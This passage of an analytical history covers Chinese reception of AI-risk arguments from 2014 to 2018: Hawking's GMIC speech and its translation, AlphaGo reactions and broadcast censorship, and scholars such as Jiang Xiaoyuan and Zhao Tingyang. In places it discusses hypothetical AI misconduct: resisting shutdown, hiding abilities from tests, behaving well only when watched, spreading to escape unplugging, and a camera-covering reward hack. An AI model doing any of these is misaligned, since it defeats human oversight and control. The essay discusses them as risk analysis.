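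Liu Dingyi, an engineer, asked the panel about Harari, who had told an audience in Beijing two days before the event that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic ones and that people alive today would see them move to Mars. Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist who had moderated the discussion, answered that Harari was contradicting himself. Harari accepts that machines so far have intelligence without consciousness. Yu said that Harari must assume machines are conscious to claim that they will end organic humanity, and that without this assumption the claim "completely" fails. He argued that a machine might predict what people like but could not understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Algorithms might manage most people, whose habits are predictable, but never the few creative minds that make the rules for algorithms. Yu also trusted that future humans would not let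 their own invention destroy them.

The usual reply is that a machine can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Bostrom says the worry is that a machine will be "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want", not that it will suddenly wake up and rebel. For this it needs only an accurate model of the world, including how people will react, and the ability to choose actions that work. AlphaGo's 3–0 victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie that May, with which Yu had opened the panel, is an example. AlphaGo won without experiencing any desire to win or understanding why people love Go.

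Yu also misread Harari. *Homo Deus* predicts rule by algorithms without consciousness, and the separation of intelligence from consciousness is one of its three main themes, which the Sichuan library's summary lists. Yu would have had a better objection if he had said that the intelligence needed to outwit humanity requires consciousness. That would be a real disagreement with Bostrom, but he would have had to defend it, and his only support was the examples from literature and faith. His confidence that people would never let AI end them also assumes that they would see the danger in time. Wei had just told the same audience that researchers still had a shallow understanding of the dangers and would keep pushing the technology forward.

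The mistake matters in practice because, on Bostrom's account, a system could become dangerous without crossing Wei's limit. Researchers could safely build anything short of that limit if consciousness were the source of the danger.

Another speaker in the same lecture series came closer to Bostrom's view two years later. In *冯象：人工智能让我们害怕什么？* ("Feng Xiang: What Does AI Make Us Afraid Of?"), which Wenhui Bao printed in April 2019, the legal scholar Feng Xiang doubted that machines that surpass people in many fields would keep accepting human control. He thought the danger came from the values people train into machines. He said that self-interest is the first principle of capitalist society, and that if machines learned it they would fight for their own interests, which would be "the beginning of humanity's destruction". He did not say that they would have to be conscious. But in his account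 the problem depends on a selfish value that a better society might avoid teaching, whereas Bostrom argues that even a machine with an unselfish goal would have reason to resist being switched off.

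## Hawking's and Musk's warnings in China

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were far more famous than Bostrom or Russell, and in 2014 both gave short, quotable warnings about AI. In August Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. On 2 December Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

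Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*, explains that the BBC interview also touched on new software that guessed Hawking's next word, which helped him communicate despite motor neurone disease. The interviewer asked how far engineers had come towards creating AI. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a rebuttal by an AI expert, quotes Hawking's answer that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. His answer contains the idea of an intelligence explosion but not the argument about badly specified goals.

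By 2017 people in China were treating Hawking's view as common knowledge. That April, Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former speech recognition researcher, noted in a question to Hawking how often Hawking had called for restraints on AI. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) also noted that this was not his first such warning.

### Twenty posts on Weibo

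Hawking opened a Weibo account on 12 April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. *Hawking joins Sina Weibo and is instant hit* (Cheng, 2016) reports that he gained more than 2 million followers within 24 hours. His first post recalled his trips to China, and users forwarded it more than 190,000 times within hours. Science and Technology Daily reported that the next morning he announced Breakthrough Starshot, a $100 million project to send stamp-sized spacecraft to the nearest star system at a fifth of the speed of light.

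Chen Xuelei, who studies dark matter at China's National Astronomical Observatories, was less impressed. He said Hawking's part in the project was more symbolic than practical, because shrinking a spacecraft and keeping a laser on it were outside a theoretical physicist's expertise (Business Standard, 2016). A Chinese AI researcher made a harsher version of this complaint the following year.

Hawking seldom posted after that. RADII's *Stephen Hawking and Chinese Pop Superstar Karry Wang Discuss Alien Immigration*, written when he was 75, counted 20 posts and 4.38 million followers. In one post he answered a video in which Wang Junkai, the leader of the boy band TFBoys, asked how people should prepare to move to another planet and how to protect traditional culture as technology develops. Tencent sponsored the exchange to promote a student contest. Many comments were about Wang, including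 one promising to study English really hard. SCMP's *Stephen Hawking mourned by Chinese netizens* (2018) mentions another post, in which Hawking told a user that we perhaps can't know whether we are dreaming.

When Hawking died in March 2018, the news was the top trending topic on Weibo. All this shows how popular he was, but it is poor evidence of interest in AI risk, since none of these posts was about it. Chinese readers could find his views on AI in a speech.

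### The Beijing address of April 2017

On 27 April 2017 Hawking gave a video address, "Guiding AI to Benefit Humanity and the Environment", at the opening of the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC), a technology industry event in Beijing. Shao (2017), in *Day one of GMIC*, wrote that the ceremony began when Hawking appeared on the big screen, and SCMP reported an audience of thousands.

Hawking argued that a biological brain can achieve nothing that a computer cannot, so machines could in theory match and then exceed human intelligence. He did not claim to know whether AI would then help people enormously, ignore them and push them aside, or destroy them. His short-term concerns were driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs. His main long-term concern was losing control of AI systems to superintelligences that do not act as people wish, and he asked what research could address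 that danger or an intelligence explosion.

Hawking then made his most technical claim, that existing tools for controlling AI, such as reinforcement learning and simple utility functions, were inadequate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A utility function is a formula that scores how desirable an outcome is. Hawking did not explain why these tools were inadequate, but the usual worry is again a badly specified goal. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt could collect them by covering the camera.

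Towards the end of the address, Hawking repeated his 2014 warning about the end of the human race, but his example was now autonomous weapons, and he went on to discuss nuclear arsenals and nuclear winter. He apologised for possibly frightening the audience, then asked them to support international treaties or sign letters to governments. The only negotiations he discussed were those at the United Nations on banning nuclear weapons, and he did not describe a treaty on superintelligence. He also called himself an optimist at heart and said the potential benefits of AI were huge.

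The conference organisers published the full text in English and Chinese on their WeChat public account. It also appeared on the games channel of the portal China.com on 30 April, as *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* (2017). The science site 知识分子 ("The Intellectual"), founded by three scholars, reprinted it on 5 May as *霍金最新演讲* (2017) ("Hawking's Latest Speech"), and the site's blog on the Caixin news portal, zhishifenzi (2017), carried it too. CGTN put human extinction in its headline the day after the speech, but it publishes in English, mainly for foreigners. The Chinese copies are better evidence that the subject was tolerated, because they mention superintelligence and loss of control explicitly and come from known publishers that had something to lose.

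### What changed in translation

The Chinese translation of Hawking's speech is more alarming than the English in several places. Hawking suggested that we might all "stop for a moment" and direct research towards AI's benefits to society as well as its abilities. The translator wrote that scientific research itself should perhaps pause (科学研究应该暂停片刻). Hawking said that AI could "conceivably" destroy us, which the translator rendered as 很可能, "very likely". The translator also changed AI taking off on its own to AI breaking free of its restraints (脱离束缚).

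Other changes weakened the warning. Hawking reported Musk's view that superhuman AI "will" harm the human race if people deploy it carelessly. In the Chinese translation, it only "may" have the opposite of a beneficial effect. Hawking also asked whether dystopic outcomes were possible, but the English transcript has "days topic outcomes". The translator apparently worked from this mistake, because in the Chinese version Hawking asks whether "topics like this today" will become reality.

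A third passage concerned a European Parliament report proposing a kill switch in every robot. Hawking said that a kill switch had not helped the scientists who shared a spaceship with HAL, the malfunctioning computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In the Chinese version, HAL only keeps the scientists out of the capsule, so Hawking's doubt about off switches is lost.

These look like mistakes made in a hurry. A censor probably wouldn't have made the danger sound more likely or left in the passage on superintelligence.

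### Eight questions, none about superintelligence

After the address the organisers put eight questions to Hawking, some from well-known figures and some from Weibo users.

| Who asked | Question | Hawking's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, Sinovation Ventures | How can we restrain internet giants that exploit users' data? | Ban the use of personal information; quantum encryption would help |
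| Fu Sheng, Cheetah Mobile | Is the soul a quantum or higher-dimensional phenomenon? | Brains and computers do not differ in essence; the soul is a Christian idea |
| Zhang Yaqin, Baidu | What comes after data and AI as a way to understand the universe? | A quantum theory that includes gravity |
| Zhang Shoucheng, Stanford physicist | Which human achievement would you describe to aliens? | Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fermat's last theorem |
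| The interviewer | Which three books should technology leaders read? | They should write books instead |
| A Weibo user | What should we always do in life, and never do? | Try to understand; never give up |
| A Weibo user | What will drive the next revolution? | Computer science, including AI, but we must control it |
| Hu Haiquan, musician and investor | Could a disaster of our own making wipe us out? | Yes: overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change, lack of water |

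Lee came closest to asking about control, but he said that humans were harder to restrain than AI, and his question was about companies. Hawking answered the Weibo user's question about the next revolution by discussing control. He did not mention AI when Hu asked about extinction, although the question gave him an obvious chance to. He may have kept to existing crises, since he said that they "remain serious threats", but a listener could reasonably have concluded that he worried more about famine than about AI.

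These questions are easy to overinterpret. The questioners had probably sent them in before anyone in China heard the speech. Hawking says in the address that the United Nations talks had begun "last week", and they opened on 27 March, so he must have prepared it in early April, when, according to China.com, the organisers' founder and chief executive visited him in Britain. The organisers also chose the questioners and introduced Hawking as the wisest mind in the world, which invited questions about souls and aliens.

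Still, Lee knew Hawking's position on AI and preferred to ask about something else. Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Shoucheng had also discussed AI in public a month earlier, on a panel of scientists and executives at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. Boao Forum for Asia's *博鳌亚洲论坛 2017 年年会简报* (2017) lists among the first points in its summary of the panel that AI replacing humans exists only in science fiction films and is not yet possible in reality. The summary does not attribute this statement to either of them, but it may help explain why they had more pressing questions for Hawking.

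Lee responded directly to Hawking's address when he spoke at the conference later that day. In the text published by his firm, 创新工场 (2017) (Sinovation Ventures), he called the future that Hawking had described real. He said it was unknown whether AI would become conscious, control humans or improve itself, but people already knew that they could produce AI applications. He then turned to what would happen to the 50% of workers who would lose their jobs. CGTN also reported him as saying that AI might one day destroy humanity but that this was still far away, a remark that his firm's text does not include. In both versions, Lee disagreed with Hawking about what deserved attention now but did not question his right to speak.

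### Zhu's black-hole physicist

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯), a computer vision researcher then at the University of California, Los Angeles, did question it. In autumn 2017, the WeChat account 视觉求索 ("Visual Quest") published his 40,000-character overview of AI. On the first page, he complains about a physics PhD who studied black holes in the 1970s and never researched AI, but is brought out every so often to predict doomsday. Zhu doesn't name him, but the description fits Hawking.

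The remark is part of a longer attack on hype. Zhu writes that friends and relatives had been sending him astonishing headlines ever since he joined WeChat the year before. That September he heard two radio hosts say that computers at Facebook had invented their own language. They said a "superintelligence" was upgrading itself within seconds until someone saved humanity by pulling the plug. Zhu compares this to a game of whispers in which the message grows at each step until people frighten themselves with it. His irritation is evidence that such stories circulated often.

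He had a point about Hawking, who had no special knowledge of how quickly AI would improve and got a hearing because he was famous. Zhu's opinion on timing deserved more weight, and he gave reasons for it. At a robot rescue contest in California in 2015, he had watched machines that seemed to drive, open doors and climb stairs by themselves. He later found out that students behind the scenes were steering nearly every movement. Zhu thought the main obstacle was that machines lacked common sense about the physical and social world.

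But all this concerns when a superintelligence might arrive, and Hawking worried mainly about whether people could control one. He was largely repeating AI researchers. His sentences about loss of control and reinforcement learning closely follow a twelve-page document that accompanied an open letter he and Musk had signed in January 2015. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the document, taking its questions about superintelligence from Eric Horvitz's plan for the hundred-year study at Stanford, which William Wang had cited as worthwhile work. Anyone who rejected Hawking's sentences because he was a physicist would therefore also have to explain why Russell and Horvitz were wrong.

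Zhu's standard of expertise is also very strict. He divides AI into six fields and says most professors know only one. He mocks the press for calling an American professor the founding father of AI, because the man was a leader in machine learning but had not worked on vision, language or robotics. This standard would disqualify almost everyone from speaking about AI as a whole, including most of the people who said there was nothing to fear.

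Hawking had made a better case elsewhere. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces an exchange from an online question session in October 2015. A teacher of AI made a complaint much like Zhu's, that the media exaggerated the danger and that students always brought up *The Terminator*. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the issue, and said the real risk was competence, not malice. He makes the same argument in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, an essay that a Chinese university has since put on its AI ethics site. His example is that someone who builds a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants. The Beijing audience heard instead that AI could develop "a will of its own". That phrase makes the danger seem to depend on consciousness, which leaves it open to the objection that Yu Hai raised against Harari in Shanghai that July.

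### Zhu's own answer

Later in the essay, Zhu takes the fear for human survival more seriously than his opening suggests. He recalls a meeting of the US defence research agency DARPA at which professors from several disciplines discussed this fear and could not agree. He told them that the ancient Chinese had already solved the problem in the character 德, "virtue". He reads it as a crossroads, which stands for a choice, combined with a heart and ten watching eyes. He concludes that a robot should imagine an action before taking it, predict how people would react, and go ahead if they would approve.

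To do this, the machine has to know what people value, which Zhu thinks it can learn by watching what they choose. His laboratory recorded which chairs students preferred to sit in, then simulated the forces on each part of the body to work out what made a seat comfortable. The idea is similar to Russell's proposal for machines that learn human preferences from behaviour, though Zhu puts less emphasis on the machine remaining uncertain about those preferences.

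To show how animals and people read one another's minds, Zhu describes a bird that hides its food only when no other animal is looking, and a man who keeps several girlfriends from finding out about each other. Both use their understanding of what others can see and would object to in order to deceive them. Zhu does not discuss the difficulty that a machine with the same skill might please the ten eyes only while they were watching, much as Turry does in Urban's story. He also sets aside the possibility that the people a machine observes are pretending. His method could help a machine that already has the goal of behaving well, but it does not explain how to make sure that a machine has that goal.

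### Musk, better known for cars

At GMIC, the audience heard about Musk's warning from Hawking, who said that he and Musk had signed the open letter and sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which drafted it. In the following years Musk had more direct contact with China, mostly about business.

Tesla began building a factory in Shanghai in January 2019. The same week, Premier Li Keqiang received Musk in Beijing and offered him permanent residence. In August, Musk debated AI in Shanghai with Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba. Attitudes had become less favourable by 2021. That April, a customer climbed onto a Tesla at the Shanghai motor show to protest about its brakes, and state media criticised the company's response. In December, many Weibo users criticised Musk himself after news that China had complained to the United Nations that its space station had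 twice had to move to avoid his satellites.

Li's welcome suggests that Musk's views on AI had not made him unacceptable to the leadership. It is weak evidence of what officials thought of those views, because they wanted his factory and might have overlooked a lot to get it. The criticism in 2021 is no better evidence, because it was about brakes and satellites.

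## Reactions to AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, already existed, unlike the machines Hawking and Musk warned about. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, developed it. In March 2016 tens of millions of Chinese people watched it beat the champion Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, a town west of Shanghai. Chinese viewers could watch the first match live, but officials reportedly banned live coverage of the second.

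### Why a board game mattered

Go, a board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago, still has millions of Chinese fans. Science and Technology Daily noted on 10 March 2016 that the game had gained the nickname "the last high ground of human intelligence" (人类智慧最后高地) after computers overtook people at chess.

The paper explained why computers had taken so long to master Go. A chess player has about 35 possible moves each turn, and a Go player about 250. A computer that looks four moves ahead faces about 1.5 million sequences in chess but nearly 4 billion in Go. AlphaGo had to explore only a small part of these possibilities because it used one neural network, trained on games between human experts, to pick out promising moves and a second to estimate who was winning. Strong players do something similar and call it intuition, which many people thought a machine could not have.

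Google counted 100 million viewers for the first game against Lee, 60 million of them in China, according to UIBE's *With Google's AlphaGo, AI gets closer to human intelligence* (2016), a page on a Beijing university's website. That would be roughly one in twelve of China's internet users. Google was promoting the match, and its count doesn't measure how long people watched. Still, no essay or book on superintelligence had an audience close to this size.

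Many Chinese commenters expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo. Ke Jie and Nie Weiping, the most famous Chinese player of an older generation, had both said publicly that Lee would win easily.

### Fear, awe and "only a tool"

The result frightened some people. *奇点降临*, the journal article that announced the arrival of the singularity that month, also describes its author's "nameless fear" (莫名的恐惧) about the match. Its argument is about loss of control. It calls AlphaGo a new species that can keep evolving by itself, and predicts that people will no longer play the leading role after the singularity.

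A news article in the same issue of *Science & Technology Review* reported that He Wanqing, a council member of the China Computer Federation, said he agreed with "AI threat theory". He thought the danger lay in people, who would go along with the machines and fail to act, rather than in AI surpassing them at everything.

Readers of the news portal Phoenix were less solemn. Zhu Shiqi's report on the first game, *AlphaGo首战胜李世石* (2016), had 164 comments two days later. The most popular, with 151 recommendations, said that beating the machine was easy because you could just pull the plug. On 11 March a reader in Sichuan wrote that robots must not become a tool for destroying humanity. These comments come from one page and can't represent Chinese opinion as a whole, but they show that some people connected a Go match with human extinction almost at once, without prompting from philosophers.

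Go players mostly reacted with awe and saw the superior machine above all as a teacher. On 16 March Science and Technology Daily wrote that the result was not the end of the world for Go, which had entered "a beautiful new world". The professional Yu Bin thought the program's understanding of the game had surpassed that of humans. Tang Weixing, a world champion, said that if he had his own copy he would play it every day, and whenever he lost he would go back to a promising position and try again. In *AI's victory raises profound questions*, Cai (2016) described replaying the first game twice and admired AlphaGo's "personality" as a player.

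AI researchers tended to play the result down. For its article, Phoenix had interviewed William Wang, who had criticized Urban's essay, and Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University. Zhou said robots were tools and no more alarming than cars that outrun people. He said serious AI research had never tried to threaten humans and could not do so, because every technique has theoretical limits and researchers know what it can achieve. He added that aircraft, however advanced, would never have chicks with real birds. Wang rejected "AI threat theory" by name and said there was no need to worry about machines smarter than people, since people had designed the programs.

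Both men also predicted that Lee would win 4–1, though Zhou thought 5–0 was possible. Zhou based his forecast on AlphaGo's published methods. He argued that a program can improve only so far by playing against itself, just as two children who are weak amateurs will not become strong ones by playing only each other, even at ten million games a day. He allowed that Google might be hiding something. AlphaGo won 4–1, and in October 2017 DeepMind described a version that had learned entirely from games against itself and had won 100–0 against the version that played Lee.

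This error weakens their reassurances about safety more than their scepticism about dates. Zhou's claim that research is safe depends on experts knowing in advance what a technique can do, and in the same interview he misjudged a technique in his own field. Wang is right that people wrote the program, but writing AlphaGo did not enable its programmers to beat it at Go or predict its next move.

The researchers had a better argument when they pointed to AlphaGo's narrowness, which was a good reason not to expect a superintelligence soon. Wang pointed out that IBM's Watson, which had won an American quiz show, proved very hard to adapt to medicine. Wei Hui, the Fudan computer scientist, said in March 2016 that solving Go did not solve language, reasoning or decision-making. In his Shanghai lecture the following year, which Wenhui Bao printed, he explained that Go was unusually suitable for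 a computer because it has a small and regular board, exact rules and a large stock of recorded games. Most problems in life have none of these.

*Science & Technology Review* printed a harsher version of this view in its next issue. *计算机科学角度分析Google AlphaGo战胜李世乭的必然性* (2016) objects to the phrase "man versus machine" (人机大战) on the grounds that a computer only carries out its instructions at high speed. Its author had nevertheless thought since January that Lee would probably lose.

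National rivalry was also part of the reaction, at first over Go itself. Xinhua's *After Go victory, challenges given to 'AlphaMahjong'* (2016) reported on 14 March that Chinese internet users were asking why the human player had not come from China, where the game was invented. At the Shanghai panel in July 2017, Lin Longnian made the clearest call to keep up in the technology.

### "Unnecessary, at least for the time being"

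Official media discussed whether AI was a threat but did not treat the question as urgent. The Xinhua report was mostly about jokes. After Lee lost his third game, Weibo users demanded that AlphaGo try mahjong, which involves luck and reading other players' faces. One said a glimpse of an opponent's expression was sometimes enough to tell how he would play, and asked whether AI could do that.

China Daily's *Are we prepared for the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2016) reported a comment from the Beijing News on 11 March that humans were the winners whatever the score, but still needed to prepare for a possible future dominated by AI. A week later, China Daily's *AlphaGo an AI giant, still not a threat* (2016) called fears that AI might control or even enslave people "unnecessary, at least for the time being", since even the best AI could not match people in thinking creatively and independently.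 China Daily publishes in English, partly for foreigners, so these pieces are weak evidence of what most Chinese people read.

The Chinese-language *Science & Technology Review*, which belongs to the national association of scientists, is better evidence. Its news article presented the views of both supporters and opponents of "AI threat theory", including Hawking's point that the danger is competence rather than malice. In the next issue, Yang Xiongli, a brain scientist at Fudan, wrote a foreword that compared AI to a devil out of Pandora's box. He expected AI to serve humanity and saw no need to panic, but he wrote that people should put on their armour and start considering how to limit the harmful tendencies of machine intelligence.

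In March 2018, after Hawking's death, the website of the Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, reposted Huxiu (2018), *霍金“人工智能威胁论”是未雨绸缪还是危言耸听？*, which asks whether Hawking's warnings about AI were foresight or alarmism. The article says that a conscious "super AI" might one day exercise government power in place of humans, and that people must prevent machines from threatening human survival. The site published this even though suggesting that anyone other than the Party might govern is sensitive in China. The article gives no verdict on Hawking and says the answer will be known in thirty years.

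Few of these opinions were new in 2016, since Urban's translated essay and Wang's reply had presented both sides the year before. AlphaGo gave editors a reason to ask about the subject and readers a reason to care. Newspapers and portals ran these pieces within days, with no announced change of policy, which suggests that the topic was already permitted.

### The match that Chinese viewers could not watch

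Ke Jie, a professional since the age of 11, was 19 when he faced AlphaGo. He had said in 2016 that he would never lose to a machine, which was part of the reason the match caused such a stir, according to Xinmin Weekly (2026). Google and the Chinese authorities organised the event together, with the local sports authority as co-host, and held it in the hall that China uses for its annual World Internet Conference. DeepMind also planned a game in which five leading Chinese players would face AlphaGo as a team, and another in which two professionals would each have AlphaGo as a partner.

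Ke lost the first game on 23 May by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Few people in China saw it live. A leaked instruction, which the California-based China Digital Times published and IBTimes UK quoted, said that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception". The ban also covered text commentary, photographs and personal accounts. Websites had to cancel any streams they had announced, and neither websites nor apps could send alerts about the match's progress or result.

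Nobody has identified the office that issued the notice. China Digital Times warns that officials sometimes give such orders orally, that the published wording may be inexact and that an order may not apply to the whole country. But three Chinese journalists also told Quartz that the authorities had orally forbidden their organisations to broadcast the event live. One was not supposed to mention Google at all, while another could name Google but not write about its products. A video editor in Shanghai said that her company had already sent staff to Wuzhen and had to call them back when the ban arrived on 19 May. The government confirmed none of this, but the accounts agree on the main point, and the ban is very probably real.

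The notice restricted live broadcasts much more thoroughly than news. *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017) reported that Chinese newspapers and websites covered Ke's defeat briefly and without naming Google, while television ignored it. Sixth Tone (2017), a state-owned English-language site in Shanghai, did name Google, and reported that most internet users supported Ke and called him a hero. Bilibili and other sites reproduced the players' moves on their own boards, though the notice had apparently forbidden that too.

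AFP's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reports two complaints posted on Weibo. One user regretted missing the chance to witness a historic moment, and another asked whether politics had become so dangerous that nobody could cover an event of such public interest.

### Google, embarrassment or fear of AI?

There are three obvious explanations, and they predict different things about which coverage would survive.

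The authorities may have wanted to keep Google out of sight. The company had closed its Chinese search site in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking, and its logos were visible throughout the official stream. If that was their aim, they would have blocked Google's footage and discouraged use of its name, but left news about Go and AI alone. Or they may have wanted to keep the country from watching its best player lose at a Chinese game. Clay Shirky of New York University Shanghai suggested something similar when he said that Google's success threatened "the specialness of the culture". In that case, they would probably have hidden the defeat regardless of who owned the program. If they feared that the match would make people afraid of AI, they would probably also have removed discussion of the danger.

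| What happened | Google's status | Embarrassment | Fear of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese viewers could watch Lee lose live in 2016 | Counts against | Fits, since Lee is Korean | Counts against |
| Officials told one outlet not to name Google | Fits | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| The notice banned alerts about the result | Not clearly predicted | Fits | Possible |
| Newspapers still reported Ke's loss | Fits | Counts against | Counts against, weakly |
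| Sites copied the moves on their own boards | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |
| Chinese media discussed AI's dangers before and after | Fits | No bearing | Counts strongly against |

Google's status in China best explains the ban on live coverage of AlphaGo's 2017 match, but it does not easily explain why the 2016 match in Seoul, also a Google event, faced no such ban. The difference may be that Google co-hosted the 2017 match in China and seemed to be trying to return to the Chinese market. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2017) mentions speculation that the ban was part of a longer effort to reduce the company's profile.

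Embarrassment better explains the ban on alerts and the contrast between Seoul and Wuzhen. But officials had helped arrange a match that Ke was likely to lose, because an online version of AlphaGo had beaten leading Chinese and Korean players that January. The sports officials who wanted the match and the censors who stopped the broadcast may have disagreed. Both motives may also have played a part. A live stream is also harder to control than a written report, because nobody can edit it first.

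Fear of AI is the weakest of the three explanations for the broadcast ban. Less than a month before the match, Chinese websites carried Hawking's speech about superintelligence and loss of control. Less than two months after it, Wenhui Bao printed the Shanghai panel's argument over whether AI might destroy humanity, along with Wei's lecture, which listed Ke's defeat among AI's recent successes. Official media were promoting AI during the match. Anyone trying to protect the public from frightening ideas about AI would have been unlikely to ban a Go broadcast while allowing this coverage.

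### Did AlphaGo change policy?

Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. The dates make this plausible, since the State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and less than two months after it beat Ke Jie.

But the government was already interested in AI before the match in Seoul. The Huxiu article treats the match as the start of a new era for AI, but notes that the State Council had made AI one of 11 priority areas in 2015. AlphaGo may have made officials more ambitious or quicker to spend money, though the order of events doesn't show whether it did. Better evidence would be testimony from the people who drafted the plan, drafts from before and after March 2016, or funding decisions that cite the match.

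The Sputnik comparison is also about falling behind a rival. Even if AlphaGo did speed up the plan, officials may have concluded only that China needed such programs of its own, without worrying about whether people could control them.

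## Chinese scholars who took the risk seriously

Some Chinese scholars were asking whether people could control such machines a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Jiang Xiaoyuan, the historian of science who in 2017 compared AI researchers to people raising a tiger, made his case in Wenhui Bao on 17 April 2015, two months after the translation of Urban's essay appeared. The reporter, Liu Liyuan (2015), interviewed him and two sceptics for the article, *人工智能是人类的“终结者”吗？* ("Is AI Humanity's 'Terminator'?"). *Science & Technology Review* reprinted it later that year in a special issue for a world robot conference.

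### A danger that people might notice too late

Jiang thought the step from weak to strong AI might take decades, but that superintelligence would follow very quickly, with predictions ranging from two years to thirty at most. If people were going to lose control of AI, he thought, they would start to lose it at the strong stage and lose it completely at superintelligence. His figures seem to be the two-year and thirty-year marks in the expert survey that Urban cited. If so, Jiang was too confident, because the median expert gave a 25% chance that the step from strong AI to superintelligence would take more than thirty years or never happen.

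He rejected the argument that a machine that imitates people can never surpass them. He said that there is no theorem that a creation cannot outdo its creator, and that children are sometimes cleverer than their parents.

Jiang had a board-game program on his computer that kept learning from experts' games on the internet, until he seldom beat it. Then he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online records, and his win rate rose from under 20% to 70%. A programmer could fix this weakness by adding a rule that makes the program learn from any opponent who keeps winning. Jiang would be frightened by a program that came up with such a rule by itself, though he admitted there was hardly any evidence of this. The later version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself had no such weakness, but it would not have met Jiang's test either, because its designers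 chose how it learned.

His main worry was that people might not recognise such a change until it was too late. He imagined that rebellious machines would agree never to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a questioner that it is human, to avoid suspicion. Turry hides its abilities for the same reason. But no observation would count against this fear, because a machine that looks harmless may be hiding something. The argument works better as a reason to study what goes on inside a system instead of relying on its behaviour in tests.

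The two sceptics doubted that any of this was near. Jay Lee (李杰) of the University of Cincinnati said that a program learns only within the limits people write into it, and that nobody can program inspiration. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science who had trained in computing, noted that scientists could not yet explain how a roundworm's 302 neurons work together, let alone the 100 billion in a human brain. But Chen shared one of Jiang's concerns. He said that human knowledge contains many conflicting values, and that nobody could control which values a machine would form from it. This is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

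In March 2016, Gu Xianfeng, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York, wrote *奇点降临*, an alarmed article about AlphaGo. In it he answered the objection, popular with Phoenix's readers, that people could just pull the plug. Nobody can delete Bitcoin, he wrote, because its records are stored on computers all over the world. If AlphaGo spread the same way, people could remove it only if governments and organisations everywhere agreed to shut down the network and wipe the disks.

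One weakness of the comparison is that Bitcoin survives because people profit from running it, whereas a runaway program would have to steal computing power, which AlphaGo needed a lot of, from owners who might notice. Gu's remarks on whether a machine can have a "self" are more useful. He proposed to judge this by behaviour, so that any system that defends itself against harm has a self, and even a computer virus has a simple one. This test avoids the objection that machines are not conscious, which other Chinese scholars kept raising for years.

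### Zhao Tingyang's three conditions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published an essay in *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态) in 2018 on the near and distant worries about the AI "revolution". He wrote that the upheaval AI might cause would be an irreparable end of humanity, or at least of human history. *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings* (Yuan, 2021) cites the line as an example of a fear to refute.

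An English translation came out the same year. *The Bostrom of China* introduced it to readers of Ding's newsletter. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, but a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Ding was then working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which may explain the comparison in his title. His summary lists four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons. The long-term worry is superintelligence, which Zhao treats as an existential risk. Zhao sets conditions for making it safe, three of which Ding describes.

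The first is boundless energy, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines do not have to compete for it. This would help if a machine's needs were limited, but Bostrom argues that a machine with almost any open-ended goal can always use more resources. Sunlight brings the Earth roughly 8,000 times as much energy as people use. If machines started at today's level of human consumption and doubled their use every two years, they would need all of it after 13 doublings, or 26 years. They might also need land, metals and freedom from interference, which solar power would not provide. Abundant energy could even make matters worse, since a shortage of electricity would help slow a runaway system.

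Zhao's second condition is a kind of bomb inside the system that destroys it if it tries to modify its own program. This is the best targeted of the three conditions, because an intelligence explosion depends on self-modification. A machine pursuing a goal would also have a reason not to set the bomb off. But the trigger is hard to define. A neural network changes its own internal settings whenever it learns, so the device would have to distinguish ordinary learning from forbidden rewriting. A clever system might also leave its own program alone and write a new one without a bomb, or persuade someone to remove the device. The bomb also would not stop a system that had the wrong goal from the start and was already capable enough to cause harm.

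The third condition is political. Zhao had long argued for a world order based on the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia* (天下), "all under heaven", which would treat the whole world as one political community with no outsiders. Such an order would address the rivalry that Lin Longnian, in the Shanghai panel printed by Wenhui Bao, gave as his reason for pressing ahead. The other two conditions also depend on it. A developer who leaves out the bomb can let a system improve itself faster, so someone has to make every developer install one.

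It is also the least likely of the three to come about in time. States would have to give up much of their independence to an authority that does not exist, and foreign critics of *tianxia* suspect that China would be at its centre. Like Bostrom's "singleton", a world authority would have no rival to correct it if it made a mistake about AI or abused its power.

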